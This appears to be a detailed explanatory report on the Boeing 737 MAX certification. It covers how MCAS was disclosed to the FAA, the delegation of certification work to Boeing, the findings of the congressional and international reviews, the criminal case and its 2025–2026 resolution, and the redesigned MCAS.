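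At the October 2019 hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, not teach them the details of its systems. This reasoning has some merit, because manuals can easily become too long and Boeing expected pilots to treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, whatever the cause. The committee objected that Boeing employees had instead cited the cost of additional certification and training in records from 2013. A different group of employees made the 2016 request, so those records do not prove why Boeing made it. But the company was pursuing the same training goal throughout, so a connection is likely.

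The committee did not decide whether Boeing had been deliberately deceptive or shown poor judgment. Hamilton acknowledged at the same hearing that pilots wanted more information and promised that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

### Boeing's reply

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, published in October 2019, found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA in fragments. Boeing said at the time that it was committed to working with the FAA on the review's recommendations, but the statement quoted in Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* does not address that finding.

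Boeing gave a fuller defense to the House committee, partly in a letter of 3 September 2020. It denied hiding MCAS from the FAA or its customers. It said its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines over many years, identifying it by name and expressly calling it a "new" system. Boeing also said it had told the FAA and international regulators many times that the final design differed from the earlier one and that MCAS now operated at low speed as well. It pointed out that FAA staff had observed the expanded MCAS during certification flight tests.

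The committee, though otherwise very critical of Boeing, accepts that the company did not hide MCAS from regulators, that it sometimes described the function as new, and that some of its communications included the wider speed range. The FAA bears part of the responsibility because staff who knew that MCAS had been extended to low speed could have asked to see an updated safety assessment.

In its defense, Boeing has said much less about the facts that determined how dangerous a false activation would be. A regulator could know the name and speed range of MCAS without knowing that it relied on one vane, that it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees or that it could do so repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of MCAS's architecture, inputs or limits of authority. The panel did not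 have access to what Boeing said in its briefings, so Boeing may have explained more in person. But the FAA needed these facts in the documents it used to judge compliance, where other specialists could check them.

The flight tests do not fill this gap, because they mostly show how an aircraft handles when its sensors work. The committee found no specific rule that required Boeing to tell the FAA about its engineers' concerns over faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation. Congress later addressed the lack of such a rule with new disclosure requirements.

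Some people at the FAA knew about the redesign, but that was little help if those responsible for pilot training did not. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual already knew of the system, but did not know that Boeing had approved a more powerful version that morning.

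## The delegation of certification work to Boeing

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying a new airliner to the manufacturer's employees. By November 2016, four months before the agency certified the MAX, it had delegated 79 of the program's 91 certification tasks to Boeing. The FAA at first kept its own engineers responsible for the safety documents on MCAS, but it later handed that responsibility to Boeing too.

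### How Boeing employees come to act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate the examinations, tests and inspections needed to issue a certificate to a qualified private person or company. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which reviewed the FAA's aircraft certification process, traces the practice to 1927, before the FAA existed, when the government appointed its first medical examiners. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". Congress kept the system anyway, and in 2012 and 2018 it told the FAA to delegate more.

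Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers to do certification work on its behalf. Some worked for the manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates that work to a company instead. Boeing, which had earlier forms of company delegation, moved to the ODA in 2009.

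Boeing runs the ODA as a unit inside the company and chooses its members, the authorized representatives, through a process the FAA oversees. A representative in engineering needs eight years of increasingly responsible experience and knowledge of the regulations. The unit's administrator must be a full-time Boeing employee who has worked with the FAA for at least five years.

Boeing pays and supervises the representatives, but when they make a finding for the FAA, they are legally separate from the company and must act independently of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this an inherent conflict of interest. It cites a former Boeing safety engineer who told The Seattle Times that engineers under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer believes that check no longer exists. The FAA can still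 remove a representative but seldom does.

### What the FAA kept and what it handed over

The FAA may not delegate certain decisions, including exemptions, special conditions and the approval of unproven technology. It has wide discretion to delegate the rest. Its own engineers are meant to concentrate on whatever is novel or critical to safety, while representatives deal with routine work.

The FAA decides which tasks to delegate when it reviews the manufacturer's certification plans. Its staff consider how critical each regulation is, how the earlier model has performed in service and how well the applicant has done in the past. They can delegate more tasks as the project advances. According to FAA procedures, the agency's involvement becomes less valuable once it trusts a representative to make the finding.

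| | Total | FAA delegated | FAA kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial division, according to the Special Committee | 93 plans | 35 (38%) | 58 |
| 2013, according to the House committee | 87 tasks | 28 (32%) | 59 |
| November 2016, according to the House committee | 91 tasks | 79 (87%) | 12 |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the share of plans initially delegated to Boeing at about 40%, which is consistent with the Special Committee's count. The House committee took its figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020). The list of tasks changed slightly between 2013 and 2016, but the FAA's share fell by about four-fifths.

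By then the FAA routinely delegated most certification work. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the inspector general. The international panel noted that the FAA had let Boeing's ODA accept certification plans, so Boeing employees could agree to the method of showing compliance and later find that Boeing had complied. The panel did not think this practice was widespread at the FAA, though it had not examined other manufacturers exhaustively.

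The panel also found that the FAA had first retained the review of system safety documents related to MCAS and then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing submitted the stabilizer's safety assessment, with its outdated failure analysis, in November 2016. If the FAA still retained the review of that document at the time, it delegated the review within the four months before certification.

According to the Special Committee, such late handovers are typical of large projects, and on the MAX the FAA had grown more comfortable with the design and the testing. Several FAA technical experts recalled managers prodding them to go faster because the MAX was nine months behind Airbus's competing aircraft. Both explanations could be true, but the experts' account deserves less weight because it comes from *Delegated to Boeing*, a thread on a pilots' forum that seems to reproduce a press report.

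The FAA can reasonably delegate a task as its engineers grow more comfortable with a design, as long as the design stays the same. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not learn of the MCAS redesign until after the Lion Air crash, according to the House committee. Its engineers could therefore grow more comfortable with MCAS while Boeing was making it more powerful. FAA test pilots in a different office knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they did not pass the information on.

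### The FAA's oversight office

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing, near Seattle, had 45 staff when the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined it in 2019, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people. A few months later, the Special Committee counted 1,004 ODA members in engineering, about 42 for each engineer in the FAA office.

The ratio alone is weak evidence of understaffing, because a regulator that checks samples of other people's work does not need as many people as they do. It is more worrying that the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programs, and that some of them were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. The panel thought the office might lack both the capacity and the experience for the work it had retained.

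The same engineers also had to audit the ODA, so every task they kept left less time for supervising Boeing. A staff shortage therefore gave the FAA a reason to delegate more and left it less able to check the delegated work. The panel recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers so that staffing would no longer limit what work it could retain.

Three unions representing FAA staff had warned the agency about this in February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX. They wrote that the office focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and devoted no significant resources to oversight. Unions have an interest in arguing for more staff, but the inspector general had reported a similar weakness in 2015. The FAA's findings about companies with an ODA often concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors rather than the possible loss of critical systems.

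### Pressure on the representatives

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure, meaning interference with the decisions they made for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing compiled the results that November, and a whistleblower later gave them to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

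Elsewhere the committee writes that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than saying they perceived potential pressure. The percentages also cover only people who answered the survey. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, though some may have stayed silent for fear of the consequences. The survey also does not show that anyone pressured the representatives who dealt with MCAS. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who led the MAX program, knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

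In late 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, most of them about its failure to correct known problems. The FAA had found that some Boeing employees who were meant to represent the agency were instead representing the company, and the settlement barred the two most senior people in the ODA from advocating for Boeing. The settlement took effect on 1 January 2016, three months before the MCAS redesign. The FAA's oversight office later interviewed representatives and made a formal finding of undue pressure. In November 2018 the agency took formal compliance action over pressure at several Boeing sites, according to an inspector general's report quoted in the forum thread *Wide-scale change to ODA in the works??*.

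FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey the agency commissioned after the crashes, 56% of respondents in its certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One survey respondent compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organization responded.

The problem persisted after the MAX was certified. Boeing later restructured the ODA, but an FAA expert panel found that managers could still retaliate against representatives through their pay and furlough rankings, The Air Current reports. In October 2024 the inspector general found that the FAA had left 15 of 34 allegations of undue pressure unresolved for more than a year, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

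### Limits on contact with FAA engineers

Boeing's procedures made it hard for a representative to take a concern to the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives with a question first had to try to resolve it within the ODA. They could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance the agency had already documented. They then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation.

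The FAA had wanted some of this, because one purpose of the ODA was to reduce the number of inquiries reaching its specialists. Boeing managers and advisers therefore filtered the inquiries. This saved the specialists time but also kept them from hearing informally that a design had changed or that an engineer was uneasy about it.

On 25 February 2016, five weeks before the program's leaders approved the MCAS redesign, one representative complained in an email that some Boeing groups described their test plans to the FAA in great detail while others gave none. The representative had "no confidence" that the FAA understood what it was accepting or rejecting, and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

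The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that authorized representatives were among the employees who questioned repeated MCAS activation and false angle-of-attack readings. It found no sign that these representatives, or those who knew of the ten-second simulator result, told the FAA.

A case from 2017 was more clear-cut because it involved a departure from the design the FAA had certified, not a matter of engineering judgment. A representative knew that the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack vanes did not work on most MAX aircraft, and did not tell the FAA. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault, although the approved design included a working alert.

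The representatives were well placed to catch the MCAS problem because they worked beside its designers and had access to the coordination sheets. The FAA had delegated certification work to them but had no reliable way of learning what they knew.

### Why the FAA missed the rating

The FAA decided which tasks to keep based largely on Boeing's account of what was new and hazardous. Boeing listed 12 significant changes to the aircraft. It included MCAS under the eleventh, "system revisions", and elsewhere described it as an addition to the existing speed trim. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021), a Seattle Times report, quotes the inspector general's finding that the FAA left Boeing to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

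The hazard rating had a similar effect. If an applicant rates a failure too low, the FAA has less reason to keep the related work instead of delegating it, even though keeping it is the agency's best chance of finding the mistake. Choosing tasks by their hazard rating works well when the ratings are right, but it is a poor way to find ratings that are too low. For example, a regulator that can examine only a tenth of all tasks has a one in ten chance of reaching any given underrated task if it picks at random, and a lower chance if it picks the tasks the applicant rates as most hazardous.

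The FAA could have compensated by checking the assumptions behind the ratings. But the Special Committee notes that regulations did not require applicants to tell the agency their design assumptions. Instead, the FAA was meant to learn the critical ones when it reviewed the applicant's proposal for showing compliance. The summary Boeing submitted for MCAS left out important assumptions about the crew.

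MCAS only partly fits this pattern, because the FAA rightly kept its safety documents at first. The agency had no reason to reconsider when Boeing changed the design, because the responsible office did not know about the change. Before any handover, the FAA could have required Boeing to state in writing that the assessment still matched the aircraft. Boeing would then have had to update the stabilizer assessment or make a false statement.

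It is uncertain whether FAA engineers would have caught the error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that their involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But an engineer who read only the stabilizer assessment would have found an analysis of the weaker MCAS, with assumptions about pilots that matched FAA guidance. The agency had also missed a serious flaw in Boeing's 787. After a battery fire in 2013, the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review. The House committee also describes cases in which senior FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favor, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

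### The case for delegation

The Special Committee gives the fullest defense of delegation, which it considers appropriate and effective. It rejects the label "self-certification" because the FAA sets the rules, supervises the representatives and remains responsible for the result. Canada and the European Union also delegate certification work. The FAA's certification service has about 1,340 staff and relies on some 7,500 designees across the industry, so it would face a large backlog if it did all the work itself. The committee adds that engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology, which designees work with every day.

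The argument about expertise is persuasive for MCAS, since few people outside Boeing could have understood the system as well as its designers. The committee's appeal to the safety record, that deaths on air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, is weaker. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but on foreign airlines, which the figure evidently leaves out. With about a billion passengers a year, including the 346 deaths would have added almost 35 per 100 million. The FAA certified the aircraft for the whole world, so a measure of its certification work should include deaths on foreign airlines.

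The Special Committee also had a mandate to review the process collaboratively and not to find fault. It still accepted that commercial priorities could conflict with an ODA's safety duties, and it asked the FAA to clarify when representatives and agency specialists should talk directly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that delegation was well established and common among the world's aviation authorities. In its view, even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator is adequately engaged and exercises adequate oversight. The FAA did not meet this condition for MCAS, because it knew too little about the system and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

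### The inspector general's audit

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published an audit of the MAX's certification and the FAA's oversight of Boeing's ODA. The office concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

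The auditors found that the FAA had still not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing the ODA, and that its engineers still struggled to combine certification work with supervision. They also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Gates reports that the auditors documented cases in which Boeing managers had pressed for a quick finding of compliance without leaving enough time for review. The auditors also described a culture within the FAA's own office driven by the demand to meet certification schedules.

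Although the FAA had taken some steps since the crashes, the inspector general was not convinced that its oversight could identify the next high-risk problem. This criticism is more serious than a finding about MCAS alone because it applies to every aircraft that Boeing's ODA helps to certify.

The audit made 14 recommendations. The FAA agreed to all of them, but set target dates almost five years away for many. One recommendation was to create a process for manufacturers to notify the FAA of any change to a system safety assessment. Another was to examine the conflict of interest when a Boeing engineer settles the details of a design and also assesses, on the FAA's behalf, whether it meets the requirements. The inspector general's office lists two recommendations as still open: clearer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training, and an update to the Changed Product Rule to cover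 new technology in existing aircraft.

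## What the investigations and courts concluded

The bodies that investigated the 737 MAX largely agree about how MCAS failed, but disagree about whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules, whether manufacturers' employees should do so much certification work, and how much the pilots and mechanics contributed to the crashes. They disagree partly because they had different mandates and access to different people and records.

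### Mandates and access

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw more of Boeing's internal records than the other investigators did. Over 18 months, its staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted two dozen official interviews. Only Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so it gives the majority's conclusions rather than the whole committee's.

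Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under Republican chair Roger Wicker, criticized the FAA as harshly as the House committee had. After 20 months investigating complaints from 57 whistleblowers, they concluded in December 2020 that the agency's safety management culture had failed. Their findings make it harder to dismiss the House committee's criticism as partisan.

The Senate inquiry is much weaker on the MAX itself. The crashes prompted the inquiry but were not its focus. The FAA left more than half of Wicker's requests for information unanswered or incomplete, and it let the staff interview only 10 of the 21 employees they requested. The staff found that some inspectors on the board that evaluated pilot training for the MAX had too little training themselves, but wrote that they could not determine how much such problems had contributed to the aircraft's certification.

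The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, so the review's independence depended on its members. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led 28 specialists from 11 agencies, and the FAA's participants had not worked on certifying the MAX. The team met for four weeks in all and spent two weeks intensively reviewing compliance documents that Boeing held. The findings are the team's, but its charter did not require members to agree on recommendations, so any one recommendation may reflect the view of only a few.

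| Body | Authors | Subject | Access | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | Democratic staff | Design, development and certification of the MAX | 600,000 pages, two dozen interviews, five hearings | Faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient FAA oversight |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Specialists from 11 agencies | Certification of the flight control system | Briefings from Boeing and the FAA, compliance documents | Compliance with the rules does not necessarily ensure safety |
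| Special Committee | Panel set up by the Transportation Secretary | The FAA's certification process | Consultation with experts | Delegation is appropriate and effective, with some improvements needed |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Committee staff | Whistleblowers' complaints about the FAA | 57 whistleblowers, about 13,000 pages, 10 FAA interviews | A failed safety culture at the FAA |
| Indonesian investigators (KNKT) | National accident investigators | The Lion Air crash | Flight data and simulator tests, among other evidence | Design, certification, maintenance and crew all contributed |

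The House committee staff's account of the second crash, in Ethiopia, drew on provisional findings from an interim report that Ethiopia's accident investigators had published in March 2020, six months before the committee finished.

### Compliance and safety

Several reviews found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA's unfinished review after the Lion Air crash identified no violation of its regulations. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects, the interaction of systems or the demands on the crew.

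Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with regulations. The House committee's staff replied that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months were clear evidence of a "fundamentally flawed" regulatory system. In the letter accompanying the panel's findings, Hart argued more mildly that as systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, regulations become less likely to cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. He also credited the existing process with an exemplary record of one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

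The committee's argument needs another step, because even a sound system accepts some risk and a crash can be bad luck. The MAX fleet had flown only about 500,000 hours when Lion Air flight 610 crashed. For a failure exactly at the FAA's catastrophic limit, the chance of a crash by then was:

500,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/2,000

Even if the aircraft had a hundred possible failures at that limit, the chance that any of them would have caused a crash by then was only about 5%. A second crash with the same cause followed within five months, so luck is a very poor explanation for the two crashes.

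The same calculation casts doubt on the premise that the MAX was compliant. One false vane reading set off each accident sequence, contrary to the single-failure principle. Boeing had shown compliance by a method the FAA accepted, but it used a hazard rating that was too low, and the aircraft was less safe than the method was supposed to guarantee. A reviewer who compared Boeing's documents with the regulations could honestly report no violation, because the error was in a judgment that Boeing had assumed was correct.

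The international panel's finding that the rules were followed concerned only the Changed Product Rule. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had not applied, or had only partly applied, some rules and methods for human factors and system integration that existed at the time. In some cases the FAA's own guidance was out of date. The panel also questioned whether Boeing and the FAA had interpreted the guidance on safety assessments consistently.

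The panel's members wanted the rule to require a whole-aircraft evaluation of every change, with criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in newer regulations. Enforcement would have been the remedy if Boeing had simply broken a rule. The members also said that the depth of an assessment should be proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft. Somebody would still have to estimate that effect before assessing it, and Boeing got this kind of estimate wrong for MCAS.

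### How far to cut back delegation

The House committee was the harshest critic of delegation. Its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five themes. The Special Committee defended the delegation system. The international panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general, but asked whether the FAA could make the procedures less bureaucratic so they did not stifle necessary communication.

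The Senate's evidence complicates the case for giving work back to the FAA. Many whistleblowers described FAA managers who sided with an airline against the agency's own inspectors. In one case, Southwest Airlines acquired 88 aircraft from abroad between 2013 and 2017 and put them into service based on deficient information. Whistleblowers warned FAA managers about the aircraft for several years. In October 2019, the director of the agency's audit office urged its administrator, Steve Dickson, to ground those that still needed inspection. Dickson refused and gave the airline several more months.

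That case involved supervising an airline, but the House committee had found something similar in design certification, where FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. Less delegation would remove the conflict of interest that Boeing's employees face when they act for the regulator, but it would not help much if the work went to FAA engineers whose managers deferred to Boeing.

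The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The House committee's leaders asked Congress for more federal oversight, and the Special Committee also wanted clearer contact between Boeing's representatives and FAA specialists. Better supervision seems the stronger proposal for a case like MCAS, because some of Boeing's representatives knew what the FAA needed to know. Supervision would work only if those representatives could freely report what they knew and the FAA's managers supported the engineers who acted on it.

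### The weight given to crews and maintenance

Indonesia's investigators gave the most weight to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. When the House committee's staff summed up the causes of both crashes, they named Boeing's engineers, Boeing's management and the FAA, but not the airlines. Elsewhere in their report, they describe at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor.

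Their mandates explain much of this difference. Accident investigators have to account for everything that contributed to a particular crash, including a badly calibrated vane and a poor handover between pilots. A congressional committee oversees the FAA and can rewrite the law under which Boeing works, but it has no authority over Lion Air. The two accounts are compatible, because a mechanic's mistake can help cause a crash even though the designers should have made such a mistake survivable.

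The Senate Commerce Committee also describes an informal test in which a whistleblower presented three crews with a runaway stabilizer in a simulator of the previous 737, which has no MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it. All three recovered the aircraft.

The whistleblower concluded that real reaction times were up to four times the four seconds Boeing had assumed, but the slowest crew in the test took eleven seconds, a little under three times Boeing's figure. The test supports the view that Boeing was too optimistic, but it also shows crews surviving a slow response. Only three crews were tested, and they did not face the combination of alarms that the accident crews did.

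More seriously, the staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one official FAA test of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. They wrote that an FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit. They also acknowledged that missing documents and interviews had limited their work on this point, so the finding is less certain than the House committee's findings from Boeing's own emails.

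### The criminal case against Boeing

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over its dealings with the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted that, through its employees, it had deceived the group about MCAS and obtained a training decision based on incomplete and inaccurate information.

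Prosecutors suspended the charge on the day they filed it, under a deferred prosecution agreement. They agreed to drop it if Boeing kept the agreement's terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. About 70% of that, $1.77 billion, was for its airline customers, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total, was a criminal penalty.

Four months earlier, Boeing had told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA. That denial and the later admission can both be true only if one distinguishes the FAA's test pilots, who knew of the redesign, from the Aircraft Evaluation Group official, who did not.

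Prosecutors also tried Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who had asked that official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual, and a jury acquitted him. His central defense was that he was a scapegoat for a systemic failure of Boeing's corporate culture, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Judge Reed O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, saw no conflict between the acquittal and Boeing's confession, because the case against the company was about that culture.

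This is only partly convincing. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit opinion, describes the charge against Boeing as an allegation that two employees intentionally misled the FAA, which is more specific than a bad culture. Still, an acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case against one person beyond a reasonable doubt, not that Boeing had kept the FAA properly informed.

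A panel came off a 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, two days before the deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, according to one of the families' lawyers writing on a legal blog (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, for reasons that concerned manufacturing and not how Boeing assessed software changes. It said Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud program far enough into its factories, where employees did assembly work out of sequence and incomplete records could lead the company to certify an aircraft wrongly.

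In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered more lenient terms, under which it would drop the charge and Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant.

The 2025 settlement included a new fine of $243.6 million. The Fifth Circuit refers to the settlement as $1.1 billion in fines, but that total evidently also includes $444.5 million for the families and $455 million that Boeing must spend on its own compliance, quality and safety programs.

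A federal judge has to approve the dismissal of a criminal charge. O'Connor dismissed this one on 6 November 2025 despite disagreeing with the prosecutors' decision. O'Connor called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since prosecutors had a signed confession, and agreed with the objecting families that the settlement did not secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public. But under the court's precedents, a judge may refuse a dismissal only if there is evidence of bad faith, such as a bribe, and not merely because the prosecutors' decision seems wrong. A refusal might have achieved little anyway, because the prosecutors had promised Boeing not to pursue the case even if the court refused to dismiss the charge.

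The families appealed under a law that gives crime victims the right to confer with prosecutors. Before the 2021 agreement, the department had violated that right. In February 2020 it told a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and later apologized. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the families' complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's own breach had ended the agreement. It also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

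The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision gave corporate defendants a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Payments from the $444.5 million fund were due to begin on 1 September (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). Each victim's estate receives an equal share of about $1.28 million.

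The criminal case is over unless Boeing breaches the new agreement, in which case prosecutors can refile the charge. Boeing's obligations last until at least the end of May 2027.

### Disclosure without a ruling on the engineering

Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts, and prosecutors dropped the charge before a trial. The company has therefore admitted that it deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group, but no court has weighed the evidence and found that it did. The admission still matters because Boeing agreed not to contradict it in public.

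The criminal courts came closest to deciding what caused the crashes when the district court ruled on who counted as a victim. According to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court held in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" relatives and representatives of people who died. The ruling connects the deception with the deaths but does not address whether the design was safe.

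The Fifth Circuit states in the background section of its 2026 opinion that the crashes "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The judges had not heard engineering evidence, and their ruling did not depend on this statement. This explanation is too narrow, because airlines had known about MCAS for four months when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

A trial would probably not have settled the engineering questions either. The jury would have had to decide whether Boeing's employees deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which evaluated pilot training, but not whether a false activation deserved a rating of "major", whether one sensor was acceptable, or whether the March 2016 redesign required a new safety assessment. If Boeing had told the group everything, pilots might have received better training, but Boeing could still have certified the same software with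 the same outdated analysis. The prosecution gave manufacturers a reason to describe their changes honestly to the regulator, but much less reason to check whether they had understood those changes.

Civil cases have continued. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). The Southwest pilots' union is also suing Boeing, alleging that the company gave it false assurances about the aircraft's safety during contract negotiations. In February the US Supreme Court declined to hear Boeing's attempt to stop that suit, as Brill reports in *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit* (2026). If the suit reaches trial, a court may have to examine what Boeing knew about the MAX's safety when it gave those assurances.

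## Changes to the aircraft and to the law after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, until 18 November 2020, while Boeing redesigned MCAS. In December 2020 a new law changed how manufacturers and the FAA certify airliners. The redesign thoroughly addresses the failure behind both crashes. The law would probably have brought the 2016 change to the FAA's attention, but manufacturers still judge first whether a change is important enough to report.

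### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing had to keep MCAS because without it the control column would have felt lighter than the rules allow. The company changed what could trigger the software, how often it could act and how far it could move the stabilizer. The table, based on the FAA's final review, matches each change to the weakness it addressed.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One false vane reading could start MCAS | The software compares both vanes and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
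| MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | MCAS stops at a stabilizer position that leaves pilots enough control with the column alone |
| Crews had to identify the failure among several alarms | Eight new or revised procedures, and training on MCAS |
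| The alert for disagreeing vanes did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on every MAX |
| A fault inside a flight control computer could also move the stabilizer | The computers cross-check trim commands and shut down false ones |
| A workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement vane | An independent check after each repair, and a test of both vanes on every aircraft before its return to service |

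The sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS from activating on the accident flights, where the vanes differed by about 20 degrees in one case and 59 in the other. With only two vanes, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to switch MCAS off. Switching it off is acceptable because the MAX flies safely without it. If the aircraft had depended on MCAS at all times, Boeing would have needed a third source of data.

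A vane that read five degrees too high would still pass the comparison. MCAS might then act earlier than it should, but only once and only up to the new limit. The comparison would also miss an error if both vanes were wrong by a similar amount. Independent failures would hardly ever cause this, but a workshop could by miscalibrating both vanes in the same way. The extra calibration checks are meant to catch such errors.

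Unlike the old cap on each command, the new limit depends on the stabilizer's position, so a further command cannot push the stabilizer past that limit.

### Less reliance on quick pilots

The FAA also changed what it expected of pilots. After the Lion Air crash, it concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could identify and correct it. Its evidence was limited to one crew, which had landed the same aircraft safely on the previous flight.

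In an August 2020 draft of its review, the FAA (2020) addressed faults in the flight control computers by requiring that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. For the difficulties the two accident crews had faced, it asked only that pilots have the means to recognize and respond to unwanted stabilizer movement and a failed vane. In the final version that November, the FAA applied the stricter requirement to those difficulties as well. The main software changes were the same in both versions, so the new wording clarified the standard more than it changed the aircraft. But Boeing could no longer justify a design by assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds.

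Boeing also had to produce an integrated safety analysis of the speed trim system, including the systems that fed data into it and those it affected. The analysis revealed that in an extremely rare failure of a flight control computer, the pilots would have had to act quickly to keep the aircraft safe. This problem had played no known part in the crashes. The cross-check between the computers removed the need for this quick response. A later, wider evaluation found that some stabilizer trim wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules, and Boeing rerouted or separated it. Both discoveries are good evidence for reassessing a whole system after a change, since a review limited to the accident sequence would probably have missed them.

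### Testing before the return to service

The FAA delegated none of the compliance findings for the MCAS redesign, but it based them mostly on evidence that Boeing had produced. More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full-time on the review, and the agency spent more than 60,000 hours on it. That total included about 50 hours of the FAA's own flight and simulator tests. The agency also analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests.

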